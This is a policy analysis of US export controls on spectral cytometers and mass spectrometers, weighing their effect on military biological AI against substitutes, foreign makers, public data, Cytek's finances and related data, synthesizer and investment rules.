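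The main disadvantage of sequencing is that it costs far more per cell, so laboratories usually measure thousands of cells from a sample where a cytometer could measure millions. As a result, sequencing can miss rare cells. If one immune cell in 100,000 recognizes a particular virus, a sample of 10,000 sequenced cells will probably contain none, while a million cells in a cytometer should include about ten.

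A 2025 talk abstract from the University of Freiburg argues for cytometry, describing most single-cell sequencing data as noisy and sparse. It says antibody methods can measure millions of cells at high resolution, which helps with studies of large patient groups. This is an advantage over the atlases behind AlphaGenome 2. Gayoso and colleagues write that such atlases rarely include enough donors to link genetic variants directly to gene activity. A cheaper measurement per person could help fill that gap, although it would cover dozens of proteins instead of thousands of genes.

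The same talk introduced CytoVI, a model that combines data from flow cytometry, mass cytometry and CITE-seq and removes technical differences between them. If it works well, a developer could pool results from several kinds of instrument, and losing access to one kind would matter less. But it would also make cytometry data more useful, because studies with different panels could be combined into one dataset.

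A laboratory can also measure dozens of proteins with a microscope by staining a slice of tissue with a few antibodies, photographing it, washing off the dyes and repeating the process with new antibodies. This takes much longer per cell than flow cytometry, but it preserves the position of every cell, which a cytometer loses when it draws the cells into a stream. The images would be better data for a model of how immune cells enter a tumor.

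No single method replaces everything a spectral cytometer does. The instrument remains the fastest practical way to measure 40 proteins on millions of individual cells, and a spectral sorter can also recover the cells alive. A program that depended on both abilities would be hindered without it. But most of the AI models described here did not need both abilities, and their developers could train them on data from sequencers, simpler cytometers or both.

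### Data that anyone can download

Public archives further reduce the effect of withholding a machine. Qadri and colleagues built CytoBERT entirely from public data and released their processed data and trained model. Zhuang and colleagues took one of their two mouse datasets from FlowRepository, a public archive for flow cytometry, and published the other themselves. A single portal yielded 27.5 million cells after filtering, which suggests that sequencing-based cell models have even more public data to draw on.

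These archives also contain data from high-parameter instruments, because scientists who publish a study often deposit their measurements. A Chinese developer who cannot buy an American cytometer may therefore still be able to train a model on data from one in Boston. However, other researchers collected the data to answer their own questions, so an archive may have plenty of samples from patients with lupus and none from sleep-deprived pilots.

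Developers are beginning to treat public data as a limit. In March 2026, Basecamp Research claimed that all current models based on sequences relied on versions of the same public databases. It said that its EDEN models had avoided this "data wall" by using a private collection more than ten times larger than all public resources combined. The company was promoting its product, so the comparison calls for caution. But if private data does give developers an edge, a state has more reason to generate its own, which strengthens premise 2. Basecamp's private data are genetic sequences, so the relevant instrument is again a sequencer.

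Public data weakens BIS's argument more for general-purpose models than for specialized military ones. A developer who wants a broad model of human immune cells can start from archives, but one who wants to predict how a particular group of soldiers will respond to a particular stress has to measure them, and then the choice of instrument begins to matter. Even that developer could train first on the archives and then collect a much smaller set of new samples, which is how GPCT learned to recognize missing genes from so few mice.

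### Learning biology from text

General language models are another route to biological capability that the rule does not cover. They gain most of their knowledge of biology from text, including textbooks, research papers and laboratory manuals. A model can learn about a discovery made with a cytometer from the paper that describes it, without being trained on the cytometer's light readings.

Some biological AI models combine the two routes. Cell2Sentence, for example, lists a cell's genes in order of activity and treats the list as a sentence. Its developers used the design of an ordinary language model and trained it on 57 million human and mouse cells and on abstracts of scientific papers, according to *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025). The cell data came from RNA sequencing.

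General language models are at least as relevant as models of cells to the concern that AI could lower barriers to biological weapons, because they can explain procedures and answer questions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but the capability it describes depends little or not at all on cytometry datasets.

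Evidence from the laboratory is more limited. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which people with little training attempted biological laboratory work, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. They found no significant difference in how many completed the whole series of tasks. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it does not measure what later models can do. It also studied novices, while the rule mainly targets states with trained scientists. If BIS refused a license for a flow cytometer, that would not reduce any help a newer model might give novices or trained scientists.

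## Whether a refused buyer can get the equipment elsewhere

The rule helps US security only if withholding American machines leaves a military program with less data (premise 4) and the gain outweighs the drawbacks (premise 5). Both premises depend on what a refused buyer does next. A laboratory in Shanghai that can't buy a cytometer from California could order one from a Chinese, Japanese or German maker. It could also use a machine already in China, or pay another laboratory to run its samples.

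### Which foreign-made instruments US law covers

Besides American-made instruments, the EAR cover some foreign-made ones, because of either their American parts or the American technology behind them.

The test for parts is called the de minimis rule. The general threshold is 25 percent of the foreign item's value, or 10 percent if the item is going to a Group E country. BIS sets lower thresholds for a few sensitive goods. Only "controlled" content counts, meaning parts that would need a license if shipped to the same destination on their own.

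That condition makes the test weak for cytometers, because 3A069 covers complete instruments, not their parts. Suppose a German company sells a $400,000 cytometer to a laboratory in Shanghai. The machine contains $150,000 of American lasers, detectors and electronics, but only one $20,000 laser would need its own license for China. The controlled share is 5 percent (20,000 ÷ 400,000), although American parts make up 37.5 percent of the machine's value.

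The test for technology is called the foreign direct product rule. It has several versions, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table. The national security version applies to a foreign-made item if three conditions are met:

- The item is the direct product of US technology or software that requires a written assurance, such as the promise an importer makes under License Exception TSR.
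- The item falls under an entry that BIS controls for national security reasons.
- The item is going to a country in Group D:1, E:1 or E:2.

BIS also considers the first condition met if the item was made by a plant, or by a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology. The country groups had not changed by August 26, 2026, when the website CustomsMobile last checked its copy of the regulations.

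This version appears to cover 3A069 instruments, because BIS controls them for national security reasons, China is in Country Group D:1, and exporters can send 3E069 technology under License Exception TSR only if the importer gives a written assurance. BIS did not discuss this in the January 2025 rule, so manufacturers have to work it out by reading the two sets of provisions together.

The table below applies these tests to a spectral cytometer for an ordinary civilian laboratory in Shanghai.

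| Where the cytometer is made | Technology used to make it | Is a BIS license needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | American | Yes |
| Singapore | American, covered by 3E069 | Probably |
| Wuxi, China | American, covered by 3E069 | Probably, because the sale is a transfer within China |
| Japan | Japanese, with few controlled US parts | Probably not |
| China | Chinese, with few controlled US parts | Probably not |

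The coverage is uneven outside China. A cytometer built in California would need a license to go to Pakistan, but the same model built in Singapore with American technology could go without one under this version of the rule, because Pakistan is not in D:1. BIS could still have jurisdiction over the Singapore machine on other grounds, such as its parts.

BIS also has much more power over some of these sellers than others. An American company with a factory in Wuxi has far more to lose by breaking US law than an independent Chinese manufacturer that sells only in China, even if that manufacturer has used American technology without permission.

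### The case that substitutes already exist

The US-China Business Council's March 2025 comment relied largely on foreign availability. It argued that export controls work only when buyers cannot get the product outside the United States, and that otherwise American companies lose sales while buyers still get the product. As evidence, it said that one Chinese firm had announced a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another had announced one with 38. It did not name the firms or the machines.

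Part 768 of the EAR sets out how BIS assesses claims of foreign availability. The item must come from a source outside the United States, be comparable in quality, and actually be available to the country in question in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. If the council's description is correct, the Chinese machines meet the first condition. The council gave no sales figures, delivery times or test results to show whether they meet the others.

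Channel count is a poor guide to quality. The unmixing experiments described earlier showed that a machine with more detectors than dyes can still produce unusable data. A fair comparison would run the same stained blood sample through a Chinese machine and an American one. It would measure how widely the results scatter and how well each machine separates faint signals from background, and check whether several machines of the same model agree. Agreement between machines would be especially important for a training dataset collected at many hospitals.

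In its annual report for 2025, Cytek Biosciences lists eight direct competitors. Six have American parent companies, one is German (Miltenyi Biotec) and one belongs to Japan's Sony. None is Chinese, although Cytek manufactures and sells in China. This suggests that Chinese makers were not yet among the leaders worldwide, though the list is not exhaustive and a company may be slow to acknowledge a new rival. Their instruments could still be good enough for many Chinese buyers.

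The council also called the rule a catalyst for Chinese development of the controlled technologies, but its evidence supports only the weaker claim that the rule may speed up work already under way. Both Chinese cytometers were on offer within two months of the rule, so their makers must have started work on them earlier. Beijing was also already trying to replace foreign instruments. The council cites China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which calls for stronger domestic manufacturing of high-end scientific instruments, and a 2023 study session on the same subject by the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership. The rule may help Chinese makers by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought American machines.

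The council said that foreign competitors' mass spectrometers are not subject to the license requirement because they are made in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Manufacturing there does not by itself exempt them, because the foreign direct product rule can apply in all three places. But the council is probably right about companies that use their own technology and few controlled American parts.

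A buyer of mass spectrometers may not need a foreign seller, because 3A069 probably does not cover general-purpose American models that can do top-down work. Premise 4 is therefore weaker for mass spectrometers than for spectral cytometers.

The council's survey of its members is less useful than its product examples. It found that US export controls had affected 43 percent of companies. Of those, 48 percent (about 21 percent of all companies surveyed) said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors, and 30 percent (about 13 percent of all companies surveyed) to other international competitors. The questions covered all US export controls, including those on chips, and the companies that answered have a commercial interest in looser rules. The results show that companies often complain of lost sales, but not how many cytometer sales they have lost because of this rule.

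### Cytek's three factories

It can be hard to separate an American instrument from a foreign one. Cytek, for example, makes its Aurora analyzers and sorters in Fremont, California, in Wuxi, China, and, since March 2025, in Singapore. The Wuxi plant also makes the smaller Northern Lights, and sends some instruments to Singapore for further assembly and testing. Cytek buys a large share of the plant's materials locally, but some of the lasers come from the American company Coherent.

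An Aurora built in Wuxi and sold in Shanghai probably needs a license, even though it never leaves China. BIS requires one under the regional stability control for transfers within China as well as exports to it, and the machine is probably the direct product of American technology, since Cytek developed its spectral design in the United States. The Wuxi plant opened in 2017, before 3E069 existed, so nobody had to give a written assurance under it then. That probably does not exempt the machine, because the foreign direct product rule depends on whether the technology requires an assurance, not on whether anyone gave one at the time.

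Engineers in Fremont also need a license under 3E069 to send the Wuxi plant new production drawings for a controlled model, and BIS would normally refuse it. This may be why Cytek warned investors that the controls could significantly harm manufacturing and research as well as sales. It called the impact "difficult to quantify".

Design work done in China could reduce BIS's control over instrument sales. At the end of 2025, Cytek's subsidiaries in Shanghai and Wuxi together owned 63 issued patents. If Chinese staff designed a future cytometer without American technology, the foreign direct product rule might not apply to it. The export control therefore gives companies like Cytek some reason to move development to China, the country BIS wants to slow down. Cytek does not say it plans to do this.

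Machines built at the Singapore plant with 3E069 technology probably need the same license for sale to China, so the plant is not a way around the rule. Cytek says in a press release, *Cytek® Biosciences celebrates one year of operations at Singapore facility*, that the plant has shortened delivery times and helps to reduce "geopolitical and trade-related risks". The plant opened two months after the rule took effect, so Cytek must have planned it before then.

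### What Cytek's revenue can and cannot show

Cytek's total revenue barely changed in the first year of the controls because larger increases and decreases within it nearly cancelled out. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from its annual report.

| Revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 200.5 | 201.5 | +1% |
| Products | 153.3 | 144.2 | −6% |
| Services | 47.2 | 57.3 | +21% |
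| United States | 92.6 | 95.2 | +3% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 62.3 | 55.9 | −10% |
| Asia-Pacific | 35.8 | 41.1 | +15% |
| Canada and Latin America | 9.7 | 9.3 | −5% |

The rule does not appear to have been the main influence on Cytek's sales in 2025. Revenue rose 15 percent in Asia, where a fall caused by the rule should have been largest. It fell most in a region that includes most of Europe, where the rule requires few licenses. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the rule was in force almost the whole year, but revenue was about 2.5 percent lower than a year earlier in the first nine months and 8 percent higher in the fourth quarter, which Cytek Biosciences (2026) called its best quarter ever.

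Cytek had other problems. It said that American biotechnology customers were struggling to raise money, so sales took longer to close. Tariffs raised its costs. It also said that changes in how the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, reimburses universities had reduced academic demand. That effect is hard to see in the totals, because Cytek's worldwide revenue from academic and government customers rose from $80.9 million to $84.8 million.

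The company's net loss grew from $6.0 million to $66.5 million in 2025, but about half of the 2025 loss came from a $33.6 million tax accounting charge, and patent litigation costs also rose. The larger loss therefore does not by itself show that the rule did serious damage.

Cytek might still have grown faster without the rule. Its revenue from China was about $20.5 million in 2025, half of the Asia-Pacific total, but the note with this figure gives no 2024 figure for China, so it does not show whether sales there fell. If they fell, sales in the rest of the region must have risen by more than $5.3 million. The Chinese total also includes services, reagents and instruments that 3A069 does not cover, such as the Athena, a conventional cytometer with up to 13 fluorescence channels that Cytek sells only in China.

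A better test would compare how deliveries of spectral cytometers to China changed after January 2025 with how deliveries to Japan and South Korea changed, where no license is needed. If the rule worked as BIS intended, deliveries to China should have fallen relative to the other two. The comparison would need to allow for tariffs and any Chinese preference for domestic suppliers.

If Cytek's sales to China stopped, it could lose at most roughly another $20.5 million a year, about a tenth of its revenue. Cytek spent 18 percent of its revenue on research and development in 2025, so if it cut that spending in proportion, it would have about $3.7 million less for new instruments. That is a real cost to a company of this size, but a small one for the United States if the rule prevents a serious military threat. BIS has not published an estimate of either the cost or the security benefit.

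### Hospitals and the council's requests

The US-China Business Council asked BIS to suspend the rule until the agency had narrowed the entries to products that only American companies can supply. If BIS refused, the council wanted a 60-day pause while officials read the public comments, or a temporary general license that would let sales continue during the review. It also wanted a permanent process for checking foreign availability and adjusting the entries.

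The request to exclude whatever Chinese firms already make would, if taken literally, remove most of the control on cytometers. Because a 64-channel machine is on the Chinese market, BIS would have to release American spectral models with 64 or fewer channels. A test based on measured performance would be more defensible, because it would release an American model only once a Chinese one could do the same work.

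The council also proposed a license exception called MED for hospitals and for organizations involved in medicine, medical research or drug development. As a fallback, it asked BIS for case-by-case review or a presumption of approval. BIS had not added such an exception by August 2026.

Some patients could benefit from such an exception. Cytek sells a 20-color panel, designed for its spectral machines, for finding the few cancer cells that remain after treatment for acute myeloid leukemia. A hospital without a spectral machine might have to split the sample among several tubes, which is harder when cancer cells are rare. Because 3A069 also covers the clinical version of the Northern Lights, a Chinese hospital may need American permission to buy a medical device that Cytek makes in Wuxi.

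However, much routine testing does not need a controlled machine. Cytek has registered in China a six-color reagent mixture for counting the main types of immune cell, and the Athena, which is not export-controlled, has more than enough channels for six colors. The rule probably hinders medical care mainly at research hospitals and for patients who need unusually detailed tests.

The exception would also be very broad. Most civilian buyers of these instruments do medical research, and so do military medical institutes. Institutes on the Entity List would still need a license, since a listing rules out most exceptions. But an unlisted hospital could use MED and then share its data with the army. A narrower exception could cover named hospitals that agree to inspections and keep records of their samples. It would help fewer patients and work only if the Chinese authorities allowed the inspections.

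### Machines already in China

A refused buyer may find it easiest to use a cytometer that someone else in China already owns. Cytek Biosciences counted 3,664 of its instruments in use worldwide at the end of 2025, including 630 placed that year, so about 3,000 were probably in use when the rule took effect. China accounted for a tenth of Cytek's 2025 revenue, and if it had the same share of the instruments, about 300 were there. This is a rough guess, and some of those machines would be models that 3A069 does not cover. But the previous section's imagined study of 100,000 soldiers would need only a few cytometers, and Cytek is one of several suppliers.

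The new entries generally do not restrict the parts and repairs that owners need to keep these machines running. The council nevertheless asked BIS to confirm that 3E069 excludes servicing and upgrades. The line between servicing and manufacturing can be unclear, because an engineer rebuilding a laser assembly in a hospital may need the same drawings as a worker building one in a factory. If BIS would not confirm this exclusion, the council wanted exporters to be able to use License Exception TSR for China.

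Manufacturers may refuse some repairs that the rule allows, for fear of breaking it. That would make the control stronger than its text requires, but it would affect cancer hospitals as well as military users. It would also give Chinese hospitals a good reason to buy their next machine from a domestic maker.

BIS chose to control complete instruments, but restricting parts may be more effective than that choice suggests. Cytek depends on one or a few suppliers for certain lasers and semiconductors, and says that approving a new supplier can take 12 to 24 months. A Chinese maker that relied on the same American lasers could face a similar delay if it lost access to them. But the same parts can be used in many other products, so BIS would have to restrict much more trade. Chinese makers may also already have other suppliers.

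A laboratory can also buy measurements instead of a machine. The two entries do not prevent it from sending samples to a contract laboratory in Germany, for example. This is practical for frozen cells from a small drug trial, but much less attractive to a military program, which would have to ship soldiers' blood abroad, get permission under China's own restrictions on exporting human samples, and reveal to a foreign company what it was studying.

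A refused buyer can avoid all three problems by using a contract laboratory inside China. If a military client sends samples to a civilian laboratory, the cytometer stays where it is and no seller is involved. BIS could argue that this change of end use needs a license, but it would first have to find out about it, and an American manufacturer has little way of knowing whose samples a customer is analyzing.

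### The value of a delay

Even if a military program eventually gets the equipment through these alternatives, the rule can still delay the program, raise its costs or help officials see where instruments are going.

How much a refusal slows a buyer depends on which alternative the buyer uses. Suppose a program plans to measure 20,000 soldiers a year for five years. If BIS refuses it a cytometer and it waits nine months for a Chinese one, it will have measured 85,000 soldiers after five years instead of 100,000, a loss of 15 percent. If it arranges to use another laboratory's machine within a month, it loses less than 2 percent. In either case, it could make up the loss by working longer hours if it had enough prepared samples.

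A difference in quality could last longer than a delay. If the best available substitute could reliably measure only 30 markers where an American machine could measure 40, every sample would yield less information until Chinese makers caught up. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained on that data would be noticeably worse.

Purchasing records could show whether such delays occur. Cytek says public institutions in many countries outside North America buy instruments through formal tenders, which leave records of what the buyer asked for and who won. Where Chinese tenders are public, researchers could compare those from before and after January 2025. Longer waits, higher prices or lower specifications would support BIS's case. If hospitals bought comparable Chinese machines as quickly and at the same price, that would suggest the rule had mainly moved sales from American companies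 to Chinese ones.

BIS can measure the third benefit, visibility, with the export filings it requires for Group D countries. A sudden rise in shipments to a small country with few laboratories could be a sign of diversion. But the filings don't cover Cytek's sales from Wuxi to Chinese customers or any sales by Chinese makers.

The presumption of denial also limits what BIS learns about buyers. An exporter that expects a refusal may never apply, and BIS then does not learn who wanted the instrument or why. The buyer may turn to a supplier that does not report to the US government. If information were the main aim, BIS could approve more sales to civilian buyers on condition that exporters report the user, purpose and later location of each machine. BIS would learn more about where the instruments went, but some buyers would get machines that the current policy denies them.

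Premise 4 is most convincing for a laboratory that soon needs a new, top-performing spectral cytometer and has no access to an existing one. It is much less convincing for a state program that can use instruments anywhere in the country. This makes premise 5 harder to defend, because the rule burdens many civilian buyers, while the program it is meant to slow down has the most alternatives.

### A test that BIS did not apply

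Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act sets a test for controls of this general kind. The government must identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not cover. Officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread to other countries. The section also requires public notice and comment.

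For the January 2025 rule, BIS relied on sections 1753 and 1754, which give it general powers to list items and require licenses for them. It did not cite section 1758 of the same law, so it did not have to follow that section's process, and it published no assessment of foreign availability. BIS has used section 1758 for other biotechnology proposals, including one on peptide synthesizers.

The test would not have ruled out the controls. Officials must consider foreign development and a control's effectiveness, but the law does not forbid a control just because a foreign product exists. BIS could have argued that Chinese cytometers were still inferior and that even a short delay was valuable. But it would have had to consider the 64-channel and 38-channel machines, the likely loss of sales by companies such as Cytek, and the instruments already in Chinese laboratories. For the spectrometers,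 it would also have had to consider whether buyers could do the same work with general-purpose models that remain uncontrolled.

Under Section 1758, the government is also supposed to propose such controls to the relevant international regimes so that other supplier countries can adopt them. If a regime has not adopted a control within three years, officials may decide whether national security still justifies the United States keeping it alone. If Japan and Germany adopted the control on spectral cytometers, refused buyers could no longer turn to Sony or Miltenyi Biotec, but Chinese makers would not be affected.

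## How the rule compares with controls at other points

Besides controlling laboratory instruments, a government that wants to slow the military use of biology can refuse sales to particular buyers, restrict the machines that make biological material, restrict the data itself, or cut off money and expertise. The United States has adopted or proposed all of these since late 2021, and China proposed its own limits in October 2026. The measures differ in what they deny and to whom, how easily the target can replace it, who bears the burden, and whether officials can check compliance.

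### Named users: the Plexon case

On August 14, 2026, BIS announced a settlement with Plexon, a Texas company that makes equipment for recording brain activity (*BIS Reaches Administrative Enforcement Settlement with Plexon, Inc*, 2026). According to Mondaq, BIS alleged that Plexon had sent eight of its OmniPlex recording systems and accessories to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences through an Asian distributor. The shipments were worth about $180,000. MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) dates them from February 10, 2022 to August 30, 2023, so they began about two months after BIS put the academy on the Entity List.

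Plexon agreed to a civil penalty of $1.7 million, more than nine times the value of the goods. BIS suspended the penalty and a five-year ban on exporting, both for five years, and will waive both if Plexon completes an outside audit of its export compliance and commits no further violations.

The systems needed a license because the buyer, the academy, is a listed party, and exporters need a license to send it anything under the EAR, even lightly controlled goods in the class EAR99. According to Mondaq, Plexon presumably ships its products without licenses routinely and correctly, which would make the mistake easy to make. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) reports that BIS settled with another American company, Coastal PVA Technology, in April 2026 over sales of EAR99 items to listed Chinese parties.

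A control on named users is much more precisely targeted than 3A069. It denies the academy everything from cytometers to spare cables but does not restrict sales to an ordinary cancer hospital in Shanghai. Most of the burden falls on exporters, who have to screen their customers and rescreen them as the list changes.

The list's weakness is that a listed institute can work through one that is not listed. BIS tried to close part of this gap on September 30, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. It later suspended the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). The suspension was due to run until November 2026, so an exporter would need to check whether BIS has renewed it. Even in force, the rule would not cover an independent hospital that shares its equipment with the army. The list also needs constant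 updating, but BIS added nobody to it in the first half of 2026.

Plexon's settlement came almost three years after the last shipment, and none of the terms that Mondaq describes would bring the eight systems back. A manufacturer that sells through a distributor also depends on the distributor to find out and honestly report where the goods are going.

The case gives BIS a good argument for controlling some items countrywide. If OmniPlex systems had needed a license for every buyer in China, Plexon would have had to apply and name the user before each sale. It could not have overlooked the requirement merely because most of its customers were harmless. Entry 3A069 imposes this kind of requirement on cytometers, but it also burdens all the harmless customers.

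### Machines that make biological material

A peptide synthesizer joins amino acids in an order that the user enters, producing a peptide or a small protein. It can lead to harm more directly than a flow cytometer, which measures cells that a laboratory already has, because the synthesizer's product could itself be a toxin and nobody has to train a model first.

BIS first asked for comments on controlling automated peptide synthesizers in September 2022. In April 2023, BIS (2023) proposed a control under section 1758, the process for emerging technologies, which it did not use for the cytometers. The proposal covered machines that were at least partly automated, could make an unbroken chain of more than 75 amino acids, and could produce 100 milligrams of peptide at 75 percent purity or better in a single run.

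The five comments on the 2022 notice raised objections that would also apply to the instrument rule. One commenter said that synthesizers could not make most toxins. The protein toxins on the control list average 300 amino acids, and the main exception is the conotoxins, which have 10 to 100. BIS agreed that the machines were currently limited to shorter toxins, but thought they could still make enough to sicken and kill people. Commenters also said that chemists can make controlled toxins by hand, that most large-scale production was manual, and that the major suppliers of the chemicals were outside the United States.

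A common complaint was that BIS should not act alone, since customers would buy the machines from Europe, where they were unrestricted. BIS replied that it would seek a control shared with other countries but could impose its own if necessary.

The Australia Group eventually agreed to a shared control on peptide synthesizers at its 2024 plenary meeting, and BIS put it into effect on December 23, 2024, in *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). BIS says this rule finalized its 2023 proposal, but the threshold had changed. The control, in entry 2B352, applies to synthesizers that are at least partly automated and can make peptides at a scale of 1 millimole or more with the largest vessels that fit them. It sets no minimum for peptide length or purity.

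The change matters because a millimole measures the number of molecules, not their weight. Each amino acid adds roughly 110 daltons to a chain, so a millimole of a 75-unit peptide weighs about 8 grams, about 80 times the 100 milligrams in the original proposal. A research synthesizer that works at a tenth of a millimole could in principle make about 800 milligrams of a slightly longer chain, so it might well have met the 2023 test, but it falls outside the final one. A production machine that makes only 20-unit peptides, which were too short for the 2023 test, is probably covered now.

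BIS still justified the control by the growing length of the peptides that such machines can make, a reason that fits the old threshold better than the new one. It had received no public comments on the 2023 text, so the new threshold probably came out of the talks among members, where a government that wants partners has to accept some of their preferences.

All members of the Australia Group control the items on the same list. A buyer that BIS refuses would also need a license to order from Germany or Japan. Members have agreed to consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused. American manufacturers also have less reason to fear losing business to European rivals. However, China is not a member, so a Chinese laboratory can still buy any suitable machine made in China.

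The synthesizer control, which is shared with other governments, took 27 months from the first request for comments. BIS imposed the instrument rule alone and without prior comment, and it took effect 24 days after the synthesizer control. BIS also expected it to bring far more license applications, with about 1,170 a year for the instruments and their technology compared with about 40 for synthesizers. Part of the difference is that synthesizers are a small, specialized market, so a control on them is easier for governments to agree on and administer.

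For high-parameter cytometers, getting allies to join the controls was probably worth more than acting two years sooner, because the Chinese laboratories that concern BIS already had these instruments and other countries were selling them. Speed can justify acting alone if a rival is about to buy something it could not get later.

### Data about Americans

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data applies one step further along the chain. The department's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) proposed the rule to carry out an executive order President Biden signed in February 2024. The department published the final rule in January 2025, a week before the instrument controls, and most of it took effect on April 8.

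The rule bars or restricts transactions that would give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies once a dataset passes a threshold, which the department counts in people over the previous 12 months:

| Kind of data | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
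| Human proteomic data | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Human transcriptomic data (gene activity) and epigenomic data (chemical marks that affect it) | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Personal health data | More than 10,000 US persons |

Removing names does not exempt a dataset. The rule also covers human samples that could yield the genomic or other molecular data, so an American company generally cannot avoid it by shipping frozen blood to a laboratory in China. If the company sells the data to a buyer in a third country, it must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to a country of concern.

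The number of people measured is a better gauge of a training dataset than the number of detectors in the instrument. CytoBERT, a model trained on mass cytometry data, seems to have been limited by its small number of donors rather than by its number of cells. The Justice Department would count a million cells from one American as one person's data, while BIS's 26-detector threshold applies regardless of how many people a laboratory measures.

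But the rule would do little to stop the kind of program that worries BIS. It protects data about Americans, while a military that wants to improve its own soldiers would collect data from those soldiers. It does not cover data from mice. It also excludes data in unrestricted public archives, so it would not stop a developer in China from downloading most of the data used to train the leading biological AI models.

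Cytometry data are hard to classify under the data rule, even when the donors are American. The department describes proteomic data as the product of a "systems-level" analysis of proteins. A mass spectrometry survey of thousands of proteins clearly fits that description, but a cytometry panel of 40 markers may not. If the panel's data count only as health data, a company could share readings from 9,000 Americans without reaching the threshold. The instrument rule and the data rule therefore overlap less than their descriptions suggest.

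The costs fall mainly on American hospitals, drug developers and data companies, which have to know whose data they hold and who has access to it. Officials can require records and audits, but penalties can't undo a transfer once the Chinese government has a copy of the data.

### Data about dangerous pathogens

Some researchers want to restrict biological data according to what an AI model could learn from them, regardless of who the donor or buyer is. In February 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI users develop biological weapons. They did so at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering.

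*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a later paper by Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues, proposes sorting pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" by how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities, with stricter handling at each level. Most biological data would stay open. Only approved researchers working in secure computing environments could use data at the upper levels, which would include measurements of how particular changes make a virus more dangerous. Several of the same researchers argued for this approach in *Science* in February 2026. No government appears to have made the scheme binding.

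Evo 2 makes poor predictions for the viruses left out of its training data, which is some evidence that such limits could work. The scheme would apply mainly to new data, since thousands of laboratories already hold copies of existing data. It would therefore be less useful for viral genomes, which scientists have published for decades. It is more promising for data from dangerous experiments that few laboratories have done, because a developer without the results would have to repeat the experiments.

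The scheme would mean delays and paperwork for infectious disease researchers, and someone would have to assign experiments to levels before the results are known. It would also constrain a small group more than a state, which can run its own experiments and keep them secret. Data from a flow cytometer would rarely reach the upper levels, since measurements of a sleep-deprived pilot's immune cells, for example, don't show how to make a virus spread. The scheme and the BIS rule are therefore meant to keep different things from different people.

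### Capital: the Treasury's proposal

On October 22, 2026, the US Treasury proposed extending its limits on American investment abroad to biotechnology. Congress had written the existing program into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which also lets the Treasury add technologies that support the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of a country of concern.

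Under the proposal, American investors could no longer buy a stake in, or form a joint venture with, a Chinese company that does any of the listed work. The list includes developing or producing "certain flow cytometers and cell sorters" and certain liquid chromatography mass spectrometers, as quoted in National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). It also includes laboratory automation, some computational tools, and DNA sequencing technology, which 3A069 leaves out. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) notes that the list covers biomanufacturing equipment in entry 2B352, to which BIS added peptide synthesizers.

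The export control on cytometers may help Chinese manufacturers gain customers. Under the proposal, the Treasury would make it harder for those manufacturers to raise American money to build better machines. The two measures together make more sense than the export control alone, although a Chinese manufacturer with customers and state support may not need American investors.

The proposal could also affect Cytek, which might need an exception to expand its own plant in Wuxi. The proposal would generally treat a company incorporated in China as a covered foreign person if it does the listed work, and National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) lists building or expanding facilities among the covered transactions.

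Laboratory equipment is a small part of the proposal. The Treasury would also prohibit investment in Chinese companies that use biological systems to develop or make drugs, from small molecules to gene therapies, which covers much of the industry. Gerrish (2026), in *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right*, argues that this would cut American companies off from promising medicines while barely slowing China. He writes that nearly half of the new molecules entering human trials in the first half of 2025 came from Chinese companies, up from 17 percent a decade earlier. American drug developers could therefore lose a lot, but China's large share is also why officials worry about depending on it.

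American companies could still license a drug from a Chinese developer if the deal gave them no ownership stake. Bills in both houses of Congress would put licensing under Treasury review as well, according to Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026). *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026) reports that investment firms had paused or were restructuring transactions because they did not know what the final rule would allow. An advisory firm found that at least 9 of 56 large licensing deals since January 2025 had structures that the Treasury might question. A lawyer at Freshfields expected European companies to gain an advantage, much as commenters had predicted for peptide synthesizers.

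The Treasury acknowledges that the restrictions could harm national security if they damage public health or American companies. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* quotes the department's request for comments on that risk.

An investment is easier to trace than a dataset because it leaves contracts and ownership records. Under the current program, the Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Its first penalty was $200,000, for failing to report an investment of $92,478. The proposal would also let the Treasury force an investor to sell a stake, but the Chinese company would keep any knowledge the investor had already shared.

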